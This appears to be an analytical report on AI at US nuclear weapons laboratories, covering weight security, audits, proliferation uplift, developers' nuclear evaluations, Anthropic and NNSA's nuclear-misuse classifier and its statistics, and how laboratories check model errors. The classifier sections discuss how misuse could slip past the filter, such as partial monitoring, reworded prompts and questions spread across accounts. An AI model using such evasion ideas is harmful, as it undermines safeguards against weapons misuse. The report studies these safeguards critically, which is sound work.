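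Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) warns that an attacker could spread malicious code through the systems behind an AI service while the service still appears to work well. The group says no company can defend against such weaknesses alone. It wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and work more closely with the companies, which is nearly the opposite of Khlaaf's remedy.

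Khlaaf thinks the AI companies neglect basic security. After a 2026 hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Khlaaf said "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the attack well before it reached Hugging Face's data. A company that can't maintain basic security is a poor choice to hold nuclear secrets, and perhaps even its own best models.

A thief can't reach model weights on Venado over the internet, and the people allowed near the machine have clearances, but an insider could still steal the weights. In 2006, local police found classified documents and memory sticks from Los Alamos in the home of a contract worker whom a subcontractor had hired to scan the laboratory's archives. Guards and closed networks had not stopped the worker from carrying the files out. Foreign intelligence services also have better reasons to recruit at a weapons laboratory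 than almost anywhere else, so a model kept there is close to people they already want to recruit.

Sending a copy of o3 to Los Alamos could not make the model safer from theft, even though the laboratory is probably a safer place to keep a model than the company, because OpenAI kept its own copies and a thief needs only one. The extra copy must have added some risk, though probably not much. The danger has also shrunk, because by late 2026 anyone could download open-weight models better than o3.

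A version of the model tuned on weapons data might exist only at the laboratory, so good security there would protect every copy. But its theft would be far worse than the theft of the untuned model, because the thief would get both a capable model and nuclear secrets.

### Official audits

Neither the Government Accountability Office nor DOE's inspector general appears to have published an audit of the AI partnerships. They have examined some of the management the partnerships depend on, and the inspector general found serious weaknesses there.

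In December 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) inspector general listed AI among the department's main management challenges and said DOE should establish a comprehensive framework for governing it. DOE said it was writing a strategy and compliance plan. The inspector general also found that some contractors were still checking their systems against outdated cybersecurity requirements. Some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, and some resisted that officer's requests as "unfunded mandates". DOE had lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees during 2025, leaving fewer people to supervise the contractors.

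The accounting firm KPMG then audited how DOE governs its computer systems. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarises the results, but the full report is not public because it contains controlled information. DOE accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations. Two of the problems KPMG found bear directly on AI. DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems, so it may not know everywhere staff are using a model. Some contracts also lacked up-to-date standard terms, and an AI company's duties to protect a laboratory's data depend largely on its contract.

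Not every audit has urged caution. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2024) wanted the department to move faster on AI in its intelligence work. It recommended that the intelligence office take steps to begin using AI, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*. A 2026 Government Accountability Office report on NNSA's science facilities mentioned AI mainly as one reason the agency's priorities might change.

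These findings support the critics' doubts about DOE's management, but they don't show that any secret or model has leaked. Most concern ordinary systems, and the classified networks may be better managed. Auditors with clearances could check by comparing Venado's access records with each user's need-to-know and reading the terms on logs and engineers in OpenAI's agreement. They could then publish their conclusions without revealing any prompts.

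## Do models add to proliferation risk, and does the nuclear filter catch misuse?

Publicly available AI models are trained on decades of open writing about nuclear physics, so they could add to proliferation risk even if the laboratories never shared secrets with AI companies. The added risk depends on the models' uplift, meaning the help they give beyond what other sources already offer. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is meant to detect attempts to get such help from Claude.

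### Material, industry and testing

Most of the work of building a nuclear weapon is making its plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States spent about 84% of the Manhattan Project's money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced this material, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, where physicists had to work out how a bomb would behave before anyone had built one.

A weapon design is of little use without the industry to produce nuclear material, as Libya's failure shows. Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it never got an enrichment plant running on a useful scale, and it gave up the programme in 2003. Governments concentrate on controlling material for the same reason. International inspectors track uranium and plutonium, export controls cover the specialised equipment, and the plants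 that produce the material are hard to hide from satellites.

Paper designs are easier to come by. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon from public information in 1976, and the government then classified his work. Young physicists at Livermore had done something similar in the 1960s, with some expert help. If people could get that far with library books fifty years ago, a chatbot that gets equally far today adds less to proliferation risk than it seems to. However, nobody built Phillips's bomb, so his case doesn't prove that such a design would work.

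A full-scale test would show whether a weapon design works, but monitoring stations around the world would probably detect it. North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than it had told China to expect, even after decades of work by a state programme. No model can supply the measurements that a country gets from its own tests. South Africa built six bombs without an acknowledged test, so testing is not strictly necessary, but it matters more to a country that wants a warhead small enough for a missile.

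OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) relies on much the same argument. It lists fissile material and specialised equipment as physical barriers, and adds that the necessary expertise is extensive and classified. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) goes further, citing the strength of existing nonproliferation controls to explain why the company did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities at all.

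These barriers are good evidence that the danger is small, but weaker evidence that models don't increase it. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough material and, once it has the material, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If a model doubles its chance of making the weapon, the overall chance also doubles, to 1 in 50,000, however hard the material is to get. (The numbers are invented.)

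The argument that models add little risk is stronger if those who can get nuclear material usually also know what to do with it. Almost anyone who can produce the material is a state or has a state's help, and states have physicists, so a model would help them little. A model's advice would matter most to a group that stole or bought material but had no scientists, though such a group may never exist.

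### The help a model could still give

A model can teach physics, translate foreign papers, write and repair simulation code, and gather scattered publications that would take a person months to find. Los Alamos wants o3 for some of these tasks, and if models save time for weapons scientists there, they probably do so for weapons scientists elsewhere. Foreign scientists would still lack the test data and facilities that make the American laboratories' use of o3 more productive.

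Even the industrial barrier depends partly on knowledge. A state building an enrichment plant has to solve many ordinary engineering problems, and a model that helps any factory with faulty equipment and late deliveries could help there too. Buying restricted equipment also involves finding suppliers and writing convincing paperwork. Help with these tasks requires no secret information, and it is harder for a filter to detect because much of it looks like ordinary business.

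Biological tests offer some indirect evidence about this sort of help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that expert reviewers found the model very strong at logistics, operational planning and choosing scenarios. The reviewers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice working on a nuclear weapon would probably have the same trouble, with fewer chances to find out what had gone wrong.

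A "dirty bomb", a type of radiological weapon, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, with no nuclear chain reaction. Hospitals and factories keep radioactive sources that could be used in one. A dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but decontaminating a city centre could be very expensive. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a dirty bomb might well meet the damage threshold without killing that many people. xAI's appeal to nonproliferation controls is weaker for dirty bombs, because those controls deal mainly with the materials and equipment for nuclear weapons.

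### What developers publish about nuclear tests

In an October 2024 statement quoted by CITP Blog, Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years. That period has now passed. Anthropic now treats its models as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It has published no comparable judgement about nuclear weapons.

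For its September 2026 card, Anthropic assessed only chemical and biological weapons risks. The card has no nuclear section and gives no score for the model's performance on nuclear questions. Expert panels scored the model's uplift from 0 to 4. The median score from biology experts was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic also ran automated tests on virology and on evading the checks that DNA suppliers make.

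Someone may still have tested the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists radiological and nuclear weapons among the subjects on which the company measures uplift with government agencies and private industry. Any results may be classified, or NNSA may not have examined this model.

Anthropic also assesses whether AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, which could matter for a state weapons programme. It gives weapons development as an example of a field where this could threaten international security. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this level, because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI research and could not replace its senior staff. This is useful evidence about general research ability, but it does not measure nuclear weapons capability directly.

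OpenAI published more about nuclear risk in 2024 than Anthropic did in 2026. For the o1 system card, OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists with government and industry experience to question a version of o1 without safety refusals. It also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on subjects relevant to nonproliferation, and reported that the released version of o1 beat GPT-4o by 20%. Another 87 questions required expert knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculation.

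The improvement over GPT-4o is evidence that models were learning the subject. But inspectors and weapon builders need much of the same knowledge, and multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. Measuring uplift would have required a trial with people, like OpenAI's biological trial at Los Alamos.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category, meaning an area that could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and better tests for these categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The framework has no such threshold for nuclear capability, so no nuclear test result can trigger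 that commitment.

The tiers in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework have much the same gap. The framework puts nuclear risk in a combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, but the middle tier covers only help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, and the examples in the top tier are biological. OpenAI says it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". That is probably true and is a good reason to work with NNSA, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing, since OpenAI's own tests of o1 showed that a partial study is possible in the open.

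OpenAI has lately been more worried about hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as the model approached that level. OpenAI has apparently not announced a new ranking for nuclear risk. The two dangers overlap, though, because someone could use a model that is very good at hacking to steal weapons information that the model doesn't contain.

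Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as a single risk domain, and the 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps them under one heading. A model could reach a combined threshold through biology alone, so readers can learn little about its nuclear ability from an overall verdict.

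### How Anthropic and NNSA built the filter

Gault reports that the list of nuclear risk indicators NNSA drew up from its red teaming is controlled but not classified. Other companies could therefore use it as Anthropic has, but outsiders can't see it.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. They could not show NNSA real users' conversations or receive classified material in return, so they tested the classifier with synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each with an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

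Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The company revised the classifier in response and repeated the cycle. This is a sensible arrangement because NNSA could correct a mistake without explaining all the physics behind the correction.

The method may also overstate how well the classifier works. The filter and the test prompts both came from NNSA's guidance, so a kind of misuse that NNSA left out could be missing from both. The final score could also be too high if, after revising the classifier repeatedly, Anthropic tested it on prompts it had already used to improve it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the company using synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic has not said whether it reserved unused prompts for the final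 measurement.

### What the test figures mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios first reported that the remaining 5.2% were harmless conversations marked as harmful, then corrected the story to say they were harmful conversations marked as harmless. Errors of this kind let dangerous requests go unnoticed, which is more serious than inconveniencing a student with a false alarm.

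Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were benign, but its percentages give an estimate. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. These misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that is roughly 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 benign ones.

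Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that a filter never raises a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in 80 prompts would be (1 − *r*)^80, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out a filter that wrongly flags one harmless nuclear conversation in 27. The detection rate has a 95% range of about 91% to 97%. Both calculations assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, an assumption that favors the filter.

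Overall accuracy is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored only 27% on this test, but it would be right nearly every time on real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a weapon.

Because misuse is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can also produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose people have a million harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and ten in which someone wants help with a weapon. A filter with Anthropic's detection rate would flag nine or ten of those ten. The table gives the number of harmless conversations it would also flag.

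| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |

If the false-alarm rate were 1%, an employee who read every flagged conversation would read more than a thousand harmless ones for each real attempt. The actual rate may be far lower, but a test with 80 benign prompts can't distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts and get no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

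### The filter on real conversations

Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, before it announced the work in August 2025. Anthropic said the classifier performed well, although real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. It did not report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the percentage of traffic covered for this stage.

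How much misuse the filter catches depends heavily on the percentage of conversations monitored. If Anthropic monitored one conversation in ten, the filter would catch only about 9.5% of the people who asked for help in a single conversation. Someone who returned for 20 such conversations would have about an 86% chance of being caught at least once, if the chances were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because a person whose wording gets past the filter once will probably get past it again.

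The classifier made some of its mistakes when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging conversations from people who were only discussing the news. A few dozen benign test prompts were unlikely to cover such conversations, because test writers can't predict future crises. False alarms tied to the news may also arrive in bursts, when analysts are busiest.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, an automated step that reviews several flagged conversations together and used that context to classify these ones as harmless. A second step can make the filter practical even if the first raises many false alarms. In the example with a 1% rate, a review that cleared 99% of the 10,000 harmless flags would leave 100, or about ten false alarms for each real attempt. The review could also clear a real attempt by mistake, especially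 if the person had spread their questions over several accounts, and Anthropic has not published how often its review does this.

The best evidence that the filter catches anything comes from Anthropic's red teamers. Some of them gave Claude deliberately concerning prompts during their routine work, without knowing that the filter was running, and it flagged those prompts. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic test because the red teamers were not writing prompts to test the filter. But they were not hiding their intentions as a careful weapon builder would, and Anthropic did not say how many of their prompts the filter missed.

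Anthropic has not announced a case in which the filter caught an outsider seeking a nuclear weapon. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the cases fell into seven areas, which included biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear cases is mildly reassuring, since attempts may be very rare, but the filter could also have missed some, and a company that found one might tell only the government.

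### Khlaaf's objection and Stephenson's request

The AI Now Institute summarises Khlaaf's view of Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". Gault reports Khlaaf's argument that if a model was never trained on nuclear secrets, getting nothing dangerous from it would not show that NNSA's examiners had asked the right questions, because the model may have contained nothing dangerous to find. Khlaaf argues that a filter built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of proper nuclear safeguards.

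Khlaaf is right about the limits of a negative result. NNSA could fix the problem by trying its questions on a model that contains the answers, such as one the weapons laboratories had trained on their own classified data. If the questions drew secrets from that model but not from Claude, the negative result would be much stronger evidence. The test would have to stay on a classified network, but NNSA could publish that it had run the test.

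The objection is weaker against the filter, which is meant to recognise people who want help with a weapon. Such people may ask Claude whether or not it can help them, and catching them would still be useful to the authorities. But if the model can't provide dangerous information, the filter is more useful for gathering intelligence than for preventing a weapon, though Anthropic presents it mainly as prevention.

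Khlaaf also told Gault in October 2025 that science does not support the idea that Anthropic's models will develop nuclear capabilities without further training. The evidence is now more mixed. Anthropic reports that its September 2026 model is better at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, which might let a model work out things nobody taught it. But in the biological tests, the same model rarely produced new ideas and kept arriving at the same design. People with clearances would have to judge whether this matters for weapons physics.

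Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. Stephenson thought the models of 2025 were not very worrying in most cases, but that it was prudent to prepare for better ones. Stephenson wanted Anthropic to give more detail about its risk model, including who might misuse Claude, what they would already have, and which part of the work Claude would make easier. Stephenson also pointed out that secrecy means the public has to trust whoever decides what goes into the classifier.

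Anthropic already publishes a risk model for biology that distinguishes people with basic technical training who want a known weapon from well-resourced teams that want a new one. It could do the same for nuclear weapons without revealing any physics. A filter for curious amateurs needs different indicators from one for a state's procurement agents. Without a stated risk model, outsiders cannot judge whether 94.8% is a good score against the people the filter most needs to stop.

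Anthropic's spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work is building systems for risks before they arrive, and that the classifier is an example. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the filter is pointless because today's models are harmless. A company that waited for proof of danger would have to build its defences after the dangerous model was in use. But the spokesperson didn't say what the future risk is, which was Stephenson's question, or how Anthropic would know that NNSA's indicators were complete.

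### Whether other developers use it

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool. No other developer has publicly said that it has implemented it. In May 2026, nine months after the offer, OpenAI was still describing nuclear threat models as something to research and discuss with national security officials. xAI's statement that it did no nuclear testing came in the same month as Anthropic's announcement, so it isn't evidence that xAI turned the offer down.

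Some companies may have adopted the filter quietly because they might not want to tell users what they monitor. Others may have found it harder to adopt than the spokesperson suggested. A developer would need NNSA's list of indicators, a classifier suited to its own product, and staff to review the flags. NNSA would also have to keep the indicators current, and it is unclear whether the agency still does that even for Anthropic since President Trump's order against the company's products.

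Even if developers widely adopted the filter, it would not cover open-weight models. Someone Anthropic bans for asking Claude about weapons can ask the same questions of a downloaded model, whose use no company monitors.

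## Do the models improve laboratory work, and are their errors caught?

Scientists at the laboratories use AI models a great deal and mostly like them, but that doesn't show that the models improve their research. Showing that would require comparing the work with how it would have gone without a model, and counting the time people spend looking for the model's mistakes. Most public statements from the laboratories and companies lack that comparison.

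### Los Alamos tries o1-preview

When OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, some Los Alamos staff were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan, and by the next day they had organised a study of the model. Almost twenty researchers each chose a technical problem and had five and a half days to solve it with the model's help. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 16 problems, ranging from alloys and power grids to the geometry of colour.

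The researchers scored the results themselves, from 1 to 5. They rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the projects and strong or better in 40%. Most thought the model was about as good an assistant as a master's or doctoral student, and many said they had worked at least twice as fast.

These scores are weak evidence of a benefit. Each researcher picked the problem, estimated the time saved and marked the answer, and there was no comparison group. Pruet and colleagues say themselves that the study was not rigorous. The individual cases are more useful, partly because they include failures:

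| Problem | Outcome with o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Moving old code to graphics processors | Same answer as the old code, 240 times faster in a simple case |
| Algebra for a quantum algorithm | About an hour instead of a day, including time to check the result |
| Schrödinger's geometry of colour | Two days instead of an estimated two weeks, after the model corrected a sign error |
| Estimating scales in combustion | Frequent hints needed, and little time saved |
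| Forecasting turbulence from a few sensors | Repeated numerical errors, and slower than the previous model |
| Controlling an unstable system | Failed, and the model insisted on wrong solutions |

The 240-fold speedup came mostly from the hardware, since a human programmer's translation would also have run faster on a graphics processor. The model's contribution was to produce the translation in two or three minutes.

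In a fusion project, a researcher used a model to design a target, a small capsule of fuel that lasers compress until it fuses. The model proposed materials and layer thicknesses, the researcher simulated the design, and the model then used the neutron yield to suggest a better one. After about ten simulations, the best designs yielded roughly 10^16 neutrons. The researcher had earlier used Bayesian optimisation for the same task, a standard technique that chooses each new design from a statistical model of past results. That method reached 10^17 neutrons fairly early and eventually well over 10^18. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well as o1-preview.

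Although the older method had found designs at least ten times better, the researcher was "very impressed" with o1-preview and thought it made a good sounding board. That may be true, but readers could not infer the difference in results from this verdict alone.

The model's explanations were also wrong in ways that were easy to miss. It recommended adding a heavy element to the capsule's outer layer because the extra X-rays would reduce early heating of the fuel. In fact, extra X-rays increase that heating, which makes the fuel harder to compress. The researcher thought a physicist would spot this error at once but someone who knew more about AI than fusion might miss it, especially when working at the speed AI encourages.

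O1-preview's failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page ranks it 151st of 247 models, and it scored 50% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best model now scores 97%. But plausible errors are still a problem with much better models.

### The session at nine laboratories

The one-day session on February 28, 2025 was far larger. Scientists at nine laboratories tried problems from their own work on reasoning models from OpenAI, including o3-mini, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI counted about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts.

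That is roughly five prompts per question, which could mean either that scientists were having productive conversations or that they had to keep correcting the model. OpenAI gave no figure for how many answers were right.

The session's rules made a clear public result unlikely. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants recorded their own observations and decided which to share. Laboratory leaders then reviewed the material, and the AI companies could flag items for removal. Outside publications could not link results to a particular model unless all the participating companies agreed. These terms probably made it easier to bring rival companies together, but they gave the companies some control over the record of how their products performed. The companies may also train new models on the approved material, which would make the same questions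 a poor test of those models.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) said a follow-up report would share the findings, but no such report appears to be public. The remaining evidence is anecdotes from enthusiastic laboratory staff, which are a good reason to run a proper test but can't replace one. Nancy Washton, a chemist at Pacific Northwest, said, "I can do five times as much working with AI." Jason Pruet, who led the o1-preview study and by then directed Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, was just as positive, saying, "Based on the energy in the room, the answer seems clear."

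Brookhaven's account is more useful because it includes disappointing results. Plata and Yazak describe in *It's Time to Jam* how Paul Baity asked a model to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation. It wrote the basic files quickly but got the particle's spin wrong and could not identify which other files needed changing. Baity had working code by the end of the day, but concluded that for moderately complex tasks, prompting the model probably takes as long as writing the code. The model gave Chuntian Cao atomic X-ray values that matched published databases, but could not solve the new problem Cao had brought. Kuan-Chieh Hsu didn't get a solution either, though the model was very good at collecting and summarising information.

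At Los Alamos, Russell Bent asked a model to summarise ways of modelling natural gas networks and then to write code for one of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) reports that the code could go straight into the existing program. Bent had earlier versions to compare it with, so this result is better evidence than most from that day's testing.

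In early 2025, the models seem to have done best on small, well-defined tasks, and they were much weaker on unsolved problems. Both findings may be out of date.

### Faster tasks and faster research

Even a large gain on one task can make little difference to a whole project. Suppose writing code takes up a third of a project and a model makes that part ten times faster. The project still takes 70% as long as before, because the other two-thirds haven't changed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the 2025 session that he hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective". Models would have to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work to finish a project even ten times faster.

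Much of the remaining work is experimental. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that testing ideas is still slow and expensive, so scientists won't try everything a model proposes. Weapons scientists are even more limited because they can't test a whole warhead.

Checking answers also takes time. If a model cuts a ten-hour task to one hour but the scientist spends eight hours checking the result, the saving is only an hour. In the o1-preview study, the researchers working on quantum algorithms noted that their gains depended on being able to check answers quickly. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in August 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". That is good evidence of demand, but usage figures don't measure how much better or faster the work became.

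### Aires Tide

NNSA's most specific claim about AI concerns Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone-shaped vehicle full of sensors to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories developed it with NNSA's Kansas City plant. NNSA (2026) announced it in June as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission and said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing".

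AI helped with the design. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without getting too hot, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. AI tools also helped place components such as sensors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

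The physics codes, running on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, still modelled heat flow and vibration. SIGNAL Media lists the AI model as "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3. *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes it only as a licensed commercial frontier model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases".

Much of the saving came from 3D printing. The engineers printed the outer structure as seven pieces at once, nested inside one another, in less than six days. Sandia National Laboratories says this significantly reduced time and cost compared with printing them one at a time. 3D printing would save that time no matter who designed the cone.

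The published times also don't match NNSA's claim. Sandia says the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. That is about five times faster, not seven. NNSA may have measured a different stage of the work. (October was also a month before President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, so the project at least began without it.)

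The cost figure is harder to interpret. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratories were producing the vehicles in weeks "at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". This seems to cover only making one vehicle after the design is finished. If so, it leaves out the design work, where AI contributed most. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team has data for comparing cost and time, but neither Sandia nor NNSA published any with the announcement.

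Sandia could separate the effects of AI design and printing by estimating the cost and time for the same vehicle with both, with each one alone, and with neither. The estimates without AI should still assume ordinary optimisation software, since that did better than a language model in the Los Alamos fusion project. Each estimate should include staff, supercomputer time and failed prototypes. A small team with senior support and a deadline might still work faster than usual whatever its tools, so the laboratories would need several projects to be confident of the result.

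They would also have to show that the cheaper vehicle does the same job. In May, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one. The version Sandia describes was half-size. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second, while a warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. The drops could test stability, sensors and radio links, but not whether the AI's design survives the heat of re-entry.

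Williams argues that the same approach could help the United States field new weapons faster. However, a warhead has to remain safe and reliable for decades, and proving this takes much of the time in a warhead programme. Aires Tide did not have to meet that standard. Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator that is not for production, and if a test vehicle fails, NNSA loses only a test.

### How the laboratories check a simulation

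Weapons laboratories had to deal with wrong answers from computers long before they had language models. Their main safeguards are verification and validation.

Verification tests whether a code solves its equations correctly. Scientists run the code on a simplified problem with a known answer, then divide the problem into smaller and smaller cells and measure how quickly the error shrinks. With many methods, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter, for example from 4% to 1% and then to 0.25%. If the error falls only from 4% to 2% and then to 1%, the code probably contains a mistake, even if each answer looks reasonable. The test works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the code.

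Validation checks whether a code's equations describe the real world well enough for their purpose. A code can solve the wrong equations correctly, so scientists compare its predictions with measurements, preferably ones they did not use to adjust it. For warheads, the measurements come from old test records and smaller experiments. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, the engineer Ross Wagnild describes a rocket flight that improved confidence in the simulation tools for the W93, a new submarine-launched warhead.

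Criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental chain reactions, shows how validation leads to a practical limit. A code calculates a multiplication factor, *k*, which equals 1 when a chain reaction just sustains itself. Suppose the code gives 0.99 for experiments in which the true value was 1. That is 0.01 too low, so a plant can't assume that a calculated 0.99 is safe. Safety staff set an upper limit on the calculated *k* that allows for such biases, then subtract a further margin.

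One of the o1-preview projects examined the statistics behind this limit. The model produced equations that led the researcher to a justification for an existing formula, then almost instantly proved the idea correct. This use was sensible because the researcher already had the formula and could follow the proof. A persuasive but wrong argument for a slightly higher limit would be much more dangerous.

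### Which mistakes could pass

A model's mistakes are easiest to catch when something outside the model quickly exposes them. Scientists can easily tell when code doesn't run, and when a model translates an old program, they can run both versions and compare the answers. Alex Scheinker uses AI to operate Los Alamos's particle accelerator, where instruments on the beam should soon reveal a bad setting.

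Code that runs but gives wrong answers is harder to catch, especially if the same model also writes the tests. If the model has misunderstood the problem, the tests may repeat the mistake in the code, and the code will then pass. A person or a different tool can write the tests instead, but this uses up some of the time saved.

Asking a model the same question more than once can expose some errors. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark based on physics research and includes experts' comments on models' answers. On one quantum computing problem, most of the models that failed gave a different answer each time, so a user who asked twice would have noticed. The experts were more worried about answers that looked reasonable but were completely wrong. Users may be more likely to stop checking a model that is right nine times in ten than one that is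 obviously unreliable.

An error in a literature summary doesn't cause a run to fail, so readers have to find it themselves. They can check the claims against the papers a model cites, but they can't easily discover that it left out the one paper that contradicts them without repeating the search by hand. Few people who ask for a summary to save time will do that.

DOE's plan to have AI search its old weapons records raises a more serious problem. If a model misreads a measurement from an old test and scientists use that number to validate a code, they might reject a correct code or accept an incorrect one. Nobody can repeat the test, so someone should check every number used for validation against the original document.

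Judgements about ageing parts may be the hardest to check. If a model wrongly classes a small change in an old component as harmless, the laboratories could still find the error when they take some warheads apart for inspection or test components separately, but perhaps not for years. The opposite error could lead NNSA to replace good parts.

Experts can often tell how far to trust their own predictions. *SciPredict*, which asked models and human experts to predict the results of experiments, found that the experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered answerable. The models were about as accurate as the experts overall, but only about 20% accurate even when they expressed very high confidence. The study did not cover warheads, and newer models' confidence may match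 their accuracy better. Until someone has tested that on the laboratories' own problems, a model's confidence is a poor reason to skip an inspection.

Williams writes that AI can support human experts but never replace their expertise and accountability. That rule is right, but it works only if the accountable people have the time and knowledge to find the errors. A scientist who reads only the model's summary before signing a report on a component is still accountable for the report, but has checked very little.

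### What remains of the warning about mathematics

Khlaaf and other critics warned in 2025 that language models make too many mistakes for nuclear work. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, which draws on Guerra and Khlaaf's report, argues that "even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds". It is about civil reactors, but the weapons laboratories also have safety thresholds, such as the criticality limit.

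The o1-preview study found sign errors, faulty algebra and a failed stability analysis, but the warning about mathematical mistakes no longer holds as a general claim about the best models. Epoch AI records that o1-preview solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems and that the best model has now solved all of them. By late 2026, AI systems were also proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and proof-checking software could confirm each step.

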